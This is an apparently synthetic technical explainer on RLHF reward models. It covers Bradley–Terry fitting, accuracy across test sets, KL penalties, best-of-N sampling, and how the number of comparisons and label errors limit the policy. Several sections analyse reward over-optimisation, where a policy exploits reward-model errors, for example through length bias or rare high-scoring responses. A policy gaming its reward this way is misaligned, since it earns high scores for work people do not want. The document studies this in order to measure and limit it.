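# Reward-model accuracy as the limit on RLHF, and how the number of comparisons, the choice of responses and label errors set it

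## How RLHF learns a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people judge to be good. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for "good", as with a helpful tone or a fair summary. People compare pairs of responses and pick the better one in each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any response, and developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, and that recipe became the standard one.

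Once the labelling is over, the reward model replaces the human labellers. It scores every response the language model produces in training, most of which no person reads. If it gives the worse of two responses the higher score, training pushes the language model toward the worse one. So the language model can improve only as far as the reward model can tell better responses from worse ones.

In reinforcement learning terms, the policy is the language model being trained, seen as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The reference policy is the same model before RLHF began.

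### One prompt, two responses

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One possible response bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another warmly acknowledges that the situation is stressful, then suggests doing one quick practice run and choosing one or two main points. Neither contains a mistake that a program could catch, but most people would still prefer one to the other.

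RLHF starts with a model that developers have already trained on example answers to follow instructions. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and a labeller reads both and picks one. The resulting comparison records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. It doesn't include a score, the labeller's reason or how difficult the choice was.

Labellers often rank more than two responses at a time, because it is quicker. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons, and they used about 33,000 prompts. These comparisons overlap a good deal, since each response turns up in several of them. When the team shuffled them all together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, and keeping each prompt's comparisons in one batch fixed the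 problem. (A raw count of comparisons can therefore flatter a dataset.)

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the instruction-following model, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training on the comparisons then adjusts the model until preferred responses tend to get higher numbers than the rejected ones.

The policy then writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. In the early work, this algorithm was usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the new policy's responses, although most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models that had not yet been through RLHF.

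### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and assumes that an item wins a comparison with probability equal to its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is $e^{r(x,y)}$, where $r$ is the reward, the formula becomes

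$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Suppose the reward model gives the warm response 1.5 and the blunt one 0.3. The difference is 1.2, and $\sigma(1.2)$ is about 0.77, so the model predicts that a labeller will pick the warm response 77% of the time. With equal scores the prediction would be 50%.

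The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a score has no meaning on its own, and developers usually set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers written by labellers averaged zero.

Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters so that the labels people actually gave come out as probable as possible. For one comparison, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, the loss to minimise is

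$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the labeller chose the warm response, the loss is $-\log 0.77$, or about 0.26, and if the labeller chose the blunt one, it is about 1.46. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.23 in the first case and 0.77 in the second, so a label that contradicts the current scores produces a correction more than three times as large as one that agrees with them. The larger correction is useful when the scores are wrong but unhelpful when the label is wrong.

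The formula allows for some disagreement, since a response with a clearly higher reward still loses sometimes. But it assumes that a single reward function underlies all the choices and that the chance of the lower-reward response winning depends only on the difference in reward. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) adds the more basic assumption that a numerical score can represent what the user wants and that a neural network can approximate that score.

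### Accuracy, and on which pairs

The accuracy of a reward model is the share of response pairs that it puts in the right order. Random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a pair ordered correctly by a small margin counts as much as one ordered correctly by a large margin. The figure means little unless the reader knows which pairs were tested and who labelled them.

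*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this matters. The researchers trained reward models on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on several other sets of pairs. The figures below are all for one reward model with 6.7 billion parameters.

| Pairs tested | Reward model | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles | 66.5% | 66.9% |
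| A summary and a minimally edited, better version | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Better versions that are also shorter | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| A summary and a copy with the people's roles swapped | 97.2% | not given |

The news figure is low but about as good as people manage on the same task. The figure for the shortening edits is only slightly lower, but it is well below what people achieve and shows a bias towards length. An average over all four sets would have hidden this difference, and the last row alone would suggest that the problem is solved.

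The labels matter as well as the pairs. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers who supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of a held-out group of labellers with 69.6% accuracy. Neither figure could have been close to 100%, because the labellers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

The pairs that matter most in RLHF are those the policy produces as it trains, and they change as the policy changes. Testing the reward model once, on responses from the starting model, therefore doesn't measure its accuracy on later pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward models were correct on about 62% of pairs in which both summaries came from a policy already trained with human feedback.

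### Training against the score

If the policy simply maximised the score, it could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average, over many responses written by $\pi$, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under $\pi$ than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and its unit is the nat. A policy identical to the reference has a divergence of 0 nats. At 5 nats, the policy's responses are typically about 150 times more probable than they were under the reference. The penalty is largest for responses that the reference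 policy would almost never have written. Stiennon and colleagues included it to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep the policy near the sort of text the reward model was trained on.

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution to this objective. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is one. If the two earlier responses, with scores 1.5 and 0.3, were equally probable at the start, the warm one ends up 3.3 times as probable as the blunt one with $\beta = 1$, 11 times with $\beta = 0.5$, and about 160,000 times with $\beta = 0.1$. Errors in the scores go through the same exponential. At $\beta = 0.1$, a score that is 0.3 too high makes its response 20 times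 too probable relative to the others, so a lighter penalty calls for a more accurate reward model.

A simpler way to use a reward model involves no further training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the reference policy writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This too amounts to a new policy, and its distance from the reference has a handy formula:

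$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Let a response's rank $u$, between 0 and 1, be the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. Ranks are uniformly distributed for single responses from the reference policy, while the rank of the best of N has density $Nu^{N-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density over best-of-N responses gives the KL divergence from the reference policy, $\log N - (N-1)/N$. This is 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) went up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Each extra nat takes nearly three times as many samples, so the divergence grows slowly with N.

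Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$ (about 0.7 nats) however large N gets, while the formula grows without limit. The derivation above assumes a smooth spread of ranks, which fails if the same response is sampled repeatedly. The formula is close for long responses, where an exact repeat among N samples is unlikely.

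### Proxy reward, gold reward and over-optimisation

RLHF trains a model to increase its score on a proxy reward, which stands in for what people really want. Checking how good a stand-in it is requires something to treat as the truth, and asking people about every response at every stage of training costs too much. Gao and colleagues used a simulated annotator instead. They took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, treated its score as the gold reward, and had it label pairs of responses in place of people. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. Because the gold score is available for any response, they could track the proxy and gold scores together. However, the gold reward is itself a trained model, with its own biases.

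Over-optimisation is further training that raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen it with human judges, who rated the summaries higher at first and then lower as the policy trained harder against the reward model. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy earns higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score no longer tracks quality, for example because it favours long and confident answers.

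### Where learned reward models remain in use

A proxy reward can come from sources other than comparisons. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes trained reward models from rules that check a final answer against a known solution and from language models that act as judges. Rules have replaced reward models for many tasks that have a correct answer. According to the November 2026 edition of Lambert's book, automatic checks drive the training on mathematics and other checkable tasks, while RLHF handles style and preferences that are hard to define. Some recipes combine the two. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, was trained for a long stage on checkable problems, followed by a final stage that combined such problems with reward models for general preferences.

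An experiment by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, suggests why learned reward models are still used. They trained copies of one small model with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. On a standard set of mathematics problems, a copy trained on mathematics with an automatic checker and a copy trained on chat prompts with a reward model did about equally well, solving 79.8% and 79.2%, compared with 71.6% for the untrained model. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges responses to open-ended requests, the mathematics copy won 29.9% of comparisons and the chat copy won 61.2%. Part of that gap comes from the prompts. With the prompts held fixed, replacing the checker with the reward model added about 4 points on mathematics problems and nearly 13 on questions from many subjects. A checker could not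 have scored responses to the chat prompts, because those prompts have no reference answers.

### What limits a reward model

In open-ended work, the policy still depends on a reward model fitted to comparisons, and that model can be inaccurate for three reasons. There may be too few comparisons. They may involve the wrong responses, so that the model learns to order pairs that rarely come up later and is unreliable on the ones that do. Some labels may also be wrong because a labeller was tired, rushed or fooled by a confident tone. Chaudhari and colleagues stress that the first two problems combine, because an accurate reward model would need an impractical amount of feedback, and a neural network fitted to much less will assign wrong scores to responses unlike those in its training data.

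Researchers study these limits in several ways. Theorists prove how many comparisons are enough, or how much damage a given error can do, usually assuming that the Bradley–Terry model holds. Simulations with a gold reward make it easy to vary the amount of data and the share of wrong labels. In controlled experiments, researchers change one feature of a real dataset, retrain, and measure the effect on the reward model or the policy. Audits check the human labels themselves, often by having other people judge the same pairs. Audits are the only one of these methods that can measure how often real labellers make mistakes, but on their own they can't measure how those mistakes affect the policy.

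## Theory of how reward errors limit the policy

A reward model can be right on average and still mislead the policy trained against it. Suppose 16 responses to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model scores each one with a small random error. The errors roughly cancel across the 16, but best-of-N sampling picks the response with the largest positive error. Reinforcement learning does the same more gradually.

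How much this costs depends on the size of the errors, and even more on which responses they fall on.

### Independent noise

In the simplest case, the proxy reward is $s = X + Z$, where $X$ is the true reward and $Z$ is noise independent of it. We assume both are normally distributed over the reference policy's responses, with mean zero and variances $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$.

If a response scores $s$, how good is it really? Let $k = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ and look at the quantity $X - ks$. Its covariance with the score is $\sigma^2 - k(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$, which is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so $X - ks$ averages zero whatever the score happens to be. Therefore

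$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\, s,$$

and the rest of the score, a share $\tau^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$, is noise. Selecting on the score buys truth and noise in proportion to their variances. If the two variances are equal, half of every improvement in the score is real. Gao and colleagues, who prove this identity in an appendix, show that it also holds approximately for noise that isn't normal, provided the noise stays within a narrow range.

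### From accuracy to gain

The correlation between score and true reward is $\rho = \sigma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$, and its square is the share $k$ above. Accuracy follows from $\rho$. The reward model correctly orders two responses drawn at random from the reference policy if their difference in score has the same sign as their difference in true reward, and these two differences also have correlation $\rho$.

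Now picture a random point on a page, scattered evenly in all directions around the centre. Its position along one line through the centre gives the difference in true reward, and its position along a second line gives the difference in score. A correlation of $\rho$ corresponds to an angle $\theta$ between the lines, with $\cos\theta = \rho$. The signs disagree only when the point lands in one of two wedges, each of angle $\theta$, which happens with probability $\theta/\pi$. So

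$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

(Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, set up the same problem as an integral and solved it numerically.)

Let $m_N$ be the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, which is about 1.77 for $N = 16$. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the highest-scoring response has an average score of $m_N\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$. Multiplying by $k$ gives its average true reward, $\rho\, m_N\, \sigma$, which is $\rho\, m_N$ standard deviations above a random response.

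| Accuracy | Correlation $\rho$ | Real share of a gain in score | True gain, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.45 | 21% | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% | 1.68 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.77 |

The 65% model gives 45% of the gain that a perfect model would, though its accuracy is only 15 points above chance. Raising accuracy from 65% to 75% adds about 0.45 standard deviations, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds less than 0.1.

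More sampling can make up for lower accuracy, but it takes many more candidates. To match the 90% model's 1.68, the 65% model needs an expected maximum of $1.68/0.454 \approx 3.70$, which takes about 5,450 candidates instead of 16. The expected maximum grows only like $\sqrt{2\log N}$, so each further increase of the same size requires far more samples than the last.

Training with a KL penalty follows the same pattern. In the normal case, the optimal policy at a KL divergence of $K$ nats gains $\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, so the 65% model needs about 4.4 times the divergence to produce the same gain as the 90% model. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that no policy can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ when rewards are normal, even with a perfect reward model, and combines this limit with one set by the number of comparisons.

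Applying these figures to a real reward model requires some care. Accuracy here means agreement with the true order on random pairs of responses from the reference policy. The 72.4% that Ouyang and colleagues reported was agreement with labellers who often disagreed among themselves, so it can't be used directly in the formula. The calculation also compares policies at a fixed N or a fixed divergence, so it leaves out reward variance and its effect on how fast reinforcement learning reaches that divergence.

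### Why the true reward never falls in this case

In the formula for $\mathbb{E}[X \mid s]$, the expected true reward is a positive multiple of the score, so a higher score means a better response on average, however noisy the reward model is. Even with a reward model that is 51% accurate, further optimisation would keep raising the expected true reward, though very slowly.

Over-optimisation does happen, though. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall in their experiments, and concluded that either the noise violated the assumptions or some other mechanism was at work. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on copies of a dataset with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold reward for the others. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell as N increased in best-of-N sampling. With another, it fell for nearly all the proxies, including some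 about as accurate as those used with the first. Something other than accuracy must therefore affect whether the gold reward falls, and the theory suggests a few candidates.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$. Normal distributions are light-tailed. When two independent normal variables have an unusually large sum, both are usually somewhat large. If the variables are heavy-tailed instead, a large sum usually comes from a single extreme value.

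An extreme score can then be almost pure error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a policy that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold. They assume that the error is independent of the true reward and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than the one above), and that the true reward has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to the reference policy's average. If the error is independent but its tail falls faster than any exponential, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average instead grows without limit.

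So the effect of optimisation depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail, at least in the families of distributions that people have analysed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results showing that optimisation remains useful where the goal has the heavier tail.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent the damage from reward errors. If the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero. This result holds even if the error depends on the true reward.

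Suppose the chance that a response from the reference policy scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that scores above 10,000 occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that raises this probability to one in a thousand, and is otherwise nearly unchanged, has an average score at least 10 higher. Its KL divergence from the reference is roughly $0.001 \times \log(10^{9})$, or 0.02 nats. If scores were normally distributed with variance one, raising the average by 10 would require 50 nats. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can't have a much higher true reward, so practically all of the extra score is error.

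The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence both keep growing, in which case the true reward may grow too. Best-of-N sampling can't produce these policies if the tails aren't too extreme. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad family of tails, the selected response's score grows at most like a power of $\log N$. This bound on the score doesn't by itself keep the true reward from falling back at large N.

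The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly looked light-tailed. The scores of 16,000 responses from a chat model were close to normally distributed. Because random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, the team also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the reference policy but gain less than 0.03 in score. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them. Still, heavy tails probably don't explain the over-optimisation that people see in ordinary RLHF.

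A developer worried about heavy tails could squash the scores into a bounded range. Under a KL penalty, this removes policies that score high while diverging little from the reference policy. It doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores. Kwa and colleagues also warn that squashing can introduce error if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with a capped reward would receive about the same penalty for a huge loss as for an even larger one.

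### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption is the one that fails in practice, and a footnote gives a small example. The true reward is standard normal. Responses within one standard deviation of the average are scored with a normal error whose standard deviation is 2, and all others are scored without error. This dependence is about as mild as dependence can be, because the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward.

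Keep the top 37% of responses by score, and their true reward averages 0.74. Keep only the top 5%, and it drops to 0.34. Excellent responses are rare, and mediocre ones with lucky errors soon outnumber them. Above a score of 6 the lucky ones are more than a million times as common. (The footnote gives the limit under extreme selection as 0. It should be 1, because among the mediocre responses the better ones need less luck, and at extreme scores this favours the top of the mediocre band. Either way the gain stays bounded, where independent light-tailed error would have let it grow forever.)

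So over-optimisation can occur just because the reward model's scores are less certain for mediocre responses than for excellent ones, even without heavy tails or a systematic bias towards bad responses.

### Errors on rare responses

Reward errors also depend on how common a type of response is in the comparisons, and this dependence is probably more important for RLHF. If only one in 1,000 of the compared responses is of a certain type, that type appears about 20 times in 10,000 pairwise comparisons, and the reward model can be badly wrong about it with almost no increase in its training loss. If the reward model gives such responses high scores, optimisation then makes them common.

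Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in their gold reward to this. In their example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better at any length, and the policy will eventually write answers too long to be good.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how bad this can get. They measure the reward model's quality by its average squared error on responses from the reference policy. Call the square root of that average $\varepsilon$. For any other policy $\pi$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

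$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\text{error}|\big] \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{2}\right]}.$$

The quantity under the root is the average squared factor by which the new policy changes a response's probability. Best-of-N sampling can multiply a response's probability by at most N, so the root is at most $\sqrt{N}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the average error on the chosen response is at most 0.2 for $N = 16$. For $N = 400$ the bound is 1, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

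Huang and colleagues prove that this bound is tight in the worst case, since for any N there are cases where best-of-N loses about $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that, for any method of choosing responses and the same average error, there is some true reward for which the method falls short of a good policy. The shortfall grows as the reference policy's coverage worsens, meaning that it writes the good policy's responses more rarely. These worst cases may never arise with a particular reward model. But when they tested best-of-N on grade-school mathematics problems, where the right answers are known, the share of correct answers with one open reward model rose at first and then fell as N grew.

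The inequality also suggests penalizing the chi-squared divergence, which equals the expression under the root minus one. It increases far more than KL divergence when rare responses become common. In the heavy-tailed example above, raising a probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand produces a KL divergence of 0.02 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about a million. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a chi-squared penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy allows a lighter penalty. Correlation therefore helps even without normal distributions, as long as the penalty fits the kind of error.

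### How little high accuracy guarantees

People usually report a reward model's accuracy, and high accuracy is even easier to achieve than low squared error. Suppose a reward model scores 999 responses in 1,000 perfectly and gives the other one a random bonus of between 100 and 10,000, unrelated to its quality. Its accuracy on random pairs is 99.9%, since it can only be wrong when one of the two responses has the bonus. The table compares its true gain under best-of-N sampling with those of the earlier models with independent normal noise, all in standard deviations.

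| Reward model | N = 16 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% accurate, independent noise | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| 90% accurate, independent noise | 1.68 | 2.38 | 3.08 | 3.50 |
| 99.9% accurate, rare large errors | 1.74 | 2.27 | 1.19 | 0.02 |

At 16 candidates, the 99.9% model is the best of the three. By 1,000 it is the worst, and at 5,000 it is hardly better than picking a response at random, because at least one candidate almost certainly has the bonus. The model gives good results when optimisation is moderate. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a similar result for fixed, imperfect objectives in general. Under their conditions, highly capable optimisation ends in catastrophe, while limiting capability to the right degree produces valuable outcomes.

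Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use a reward model's accuracy to bound the harm its errors cause. They define the error rate as the share of random pairs of responses from the reference policy that the reward model ranks wrongly (one minus its accuracy), with ties counted as half. A policy's win rate is the chance that its response beats one from the reference policy. When best-of-N chooses among N sampled responses, reward errors lower the win rate by at most N times the error rate, up to constant and logarithmic factors. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no other way of choosing among sampled responses does better in the worst case.

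A win rate can't fall by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing once it reaches 1. At 72% accuracy, which is ordinary for a reward model, the error rate is 0.28 and the bound exceeds 1 with four candidates. Even 99% accuracy guarantees nothing beyond about 100 candidates. The 65% model in the table does well with 5,000 candidates only because its errors are independent and normal.

A good win rate also does not ensure a good average reward. Sriraman and Block show that expected true reward can fall a lot even when the reward model misorders only a small share of pairs. If the reward model gives its top score to the worst of 1,000 responses, that mistake misorders about 0.2% of pairs, whether the response is slightly worse than the rest or disastrous.

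They do offer a simple fix for the win rate, which is to choose at random from the top $1/M$ of the candidates instead of taking the top-scoring response. The loss then depends on M and stops growing with N. With the 99.9% model and 5,000 candidates, the top 1% contains 50 responses, about five of which carry the bonus, and the true gain is about 2.4 instead of 0.02.

M is hard to set because it depends on how common the bad errors are, which an ordinary test set won't show. When labellers agree with one another on only 73% of comparisons, a reward model that is wrong about one response in 1,000 looks the same as one that is never wrong.

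## Experiments on the number of comparisons

More comparisons should reduce a reward model's errors. Most of the direct evidence on how quickly the errors fall, and how much the policy improves as a result, comes from experiments with a simulated annotator.

### The first sweep over dataset size

Later experiments followed the design of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, of which they kept 10,000 for testing. It always labelled the response with the higher gold score as the better one, so the labels contained no noise. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.2 billion.

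Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. The gold score followed one curve for best-of-N sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. With independent normal noise, the true gain is $\rho\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ at a divergence of $K$ nats, which is a straight line in $d$. So $\alpha$ corresponds to $\sqrt2\rho\sigma$, and $\beta$ measures how far the gain departs from that line. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ doubles the peak's height and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs.

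Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it can't be right near the start of training.

With these curves, the effect of the dataset can be described by how it changes $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Both changed smoothly as the team varied the size of the reward model, and for reinforcement learning the team could hold $\alpha$ fixed. When the team varied the number of comparisons, more data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ followed no clear pattern. The team acknowledged that their scaling with data is "not as cleanly described".

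### Below 2,000 comparisons

In the sweep, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and optimising against them hardly raised the gold score. Above that number, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

A small dataset also means few training steps, which could have explained the threshold. To check, Gao and colleagues trained some reward models for four passes over the same comparisons. A reward model that gives every pair even odds has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693.

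| Distinct comparisons | Passes | Loss on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.686 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.684 |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.655 |

The second and third rows use the same number of training steps. Training on four times as many comparisons brought the loss more than five times as far below chance as one pass over 2,000 did. Three extra passes over the same 2,000 barely changed the loss and left the gold score unchanged. At least at this scale, new comparisons improved the reward models much more than extra passes over old ones.

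The threshold of 2,000 comparisons probably doesn't apply to every setup. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger reward models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to reach it. They mention that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artefact of their setup. More recent experiments by Aouad and colleagues, described below, start at 600 comparisons and use newer base models. About three of the ten reward models in their main fit were trained on 2,000 comparisons or fewer, and one smooth curve fits all ten closely, which would be odd if those three had learned nothing.

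Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whether the loss came from a bigger model or from more data, but they called their evidence weak. If they are right, a developer could ignore where the accuracy came from.

### A ceiling on what comparisons can buy

Aouad and colleagues worked on the missing formula in September 2026. They began with a theorem that gives an upper bound on how much any method can gain from a given number of comparisons.

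Imagine a large stock of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response in the stock a suitable answer with probability $p$, independently of the others. An annotator compares $M$ pairs, picked without knowing the rewards or the prompt that will come up later. A policy then sees the prompt and the labels and chooses a suitable response, staying on average within $K$ nats of a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The gain $\Delta$ is how far the expected reward of its choice exceeds $\mu$. Then

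$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Each term inside the minimum has its own short proof.

Under the reference policy, the choice is independent of the rewards, so the chosen reward is a normal draw. A standard inequality limits how much an average can shift when a distribution diverges by $K$ nats from the original. For a normal variable, it gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

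The second is a counting argument. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The best conceivable policy would know the exact reward of every compared response and take the highest suitable one, and the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. (The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of taking a response outside the comparisons.)

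The counting argument holds for any kind of label, including noisy ones, and for any way of fitting the reward model. The ceiling would be the same if the annotator wrote down a perfectly accurate score for every response instead of choosing between two.

Aouad and colleagues describe a dataset that gets near the ceiling. It contains a comparison of every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which uses up the $M$ comparisons and reveals the full ranking. When $M$ is large and enough divergence is allowed, picking the top suitable response gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(p\sqrt{2M})}$. Taking the square root of $2M$ only halves its logarithm, so in the limit this gain is at least about 71% of the ceiling. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, ranking the responses by their share of wins does nearly as well once there are enough responses.

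### Returns to data under the bound

In the most favourable case, $p = 1$, every comparison bears on every prompt. If the divergence is also unlimited, the ceiling is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2001}$, or $3.90\sigma$, with 1,000 comparisons and $4.94\sigma$ with 100,000. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons therefore raises the ceiling by about 27%.

The gain from the constructive method, which ranks the responses and takes the best, grows somewhat faster than the ceiling on that gain. Ranking 44 responses yields about $2.2\sigma$ and ranking 447 yields about $3.0\sigma$, a rise of a little over a third for the same hundredfold increase in comparisons.

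The value of $p$ matters a good deal more. Aouad and colleagues treat it as a stylised measure of how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to another. At $p = 0.001$, the ceiling more than doubles, from $1.48\sigma$ with 1,000 comparisons to $3.26\sigma$ with 100,000. While $pM$ is well below 1, the ceiling grows like $\sqrt{M}$, and the slow logarithmic growth starts only when a typical prompt already has several relevant comparisons. The 27% therefore describes a dataset that already has many relevant comparisons for the prompts in question, and labelling a new kind of prompt can raise the ceiling much more.

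### How hard to optimise against a given dataset

The minimum in the bound also suggests when to stop optimising. While $K$ is smaller than $\log(1+2pM)$, the divergence determines the bound, and stopping would forgo possible gains. Once $K$ is larger, further divergence can't raise the bound and, with an imperfect proxy, may lower the true reward. The table gives the crossing point for $p = 1$.

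| Comparisons | Ceiling | Crossing point | N with the same divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3.90\sigma$ | 7.6 nats | 5,400 |
| 10,000 | $4.45\sigma$ | 9.9 nats | 54,000 |
| 100,000 | $4.94\sigma$ | 12.2 nats | 540,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $5.39\sigma$ | 14.5 nats | 5.4 million |

Doubling the number of comparisons justifies about 0.7 nats more KL divergence, or roughly twice as many candidates in best-of-N sampling. Doubling the divergence as well is probably too much.

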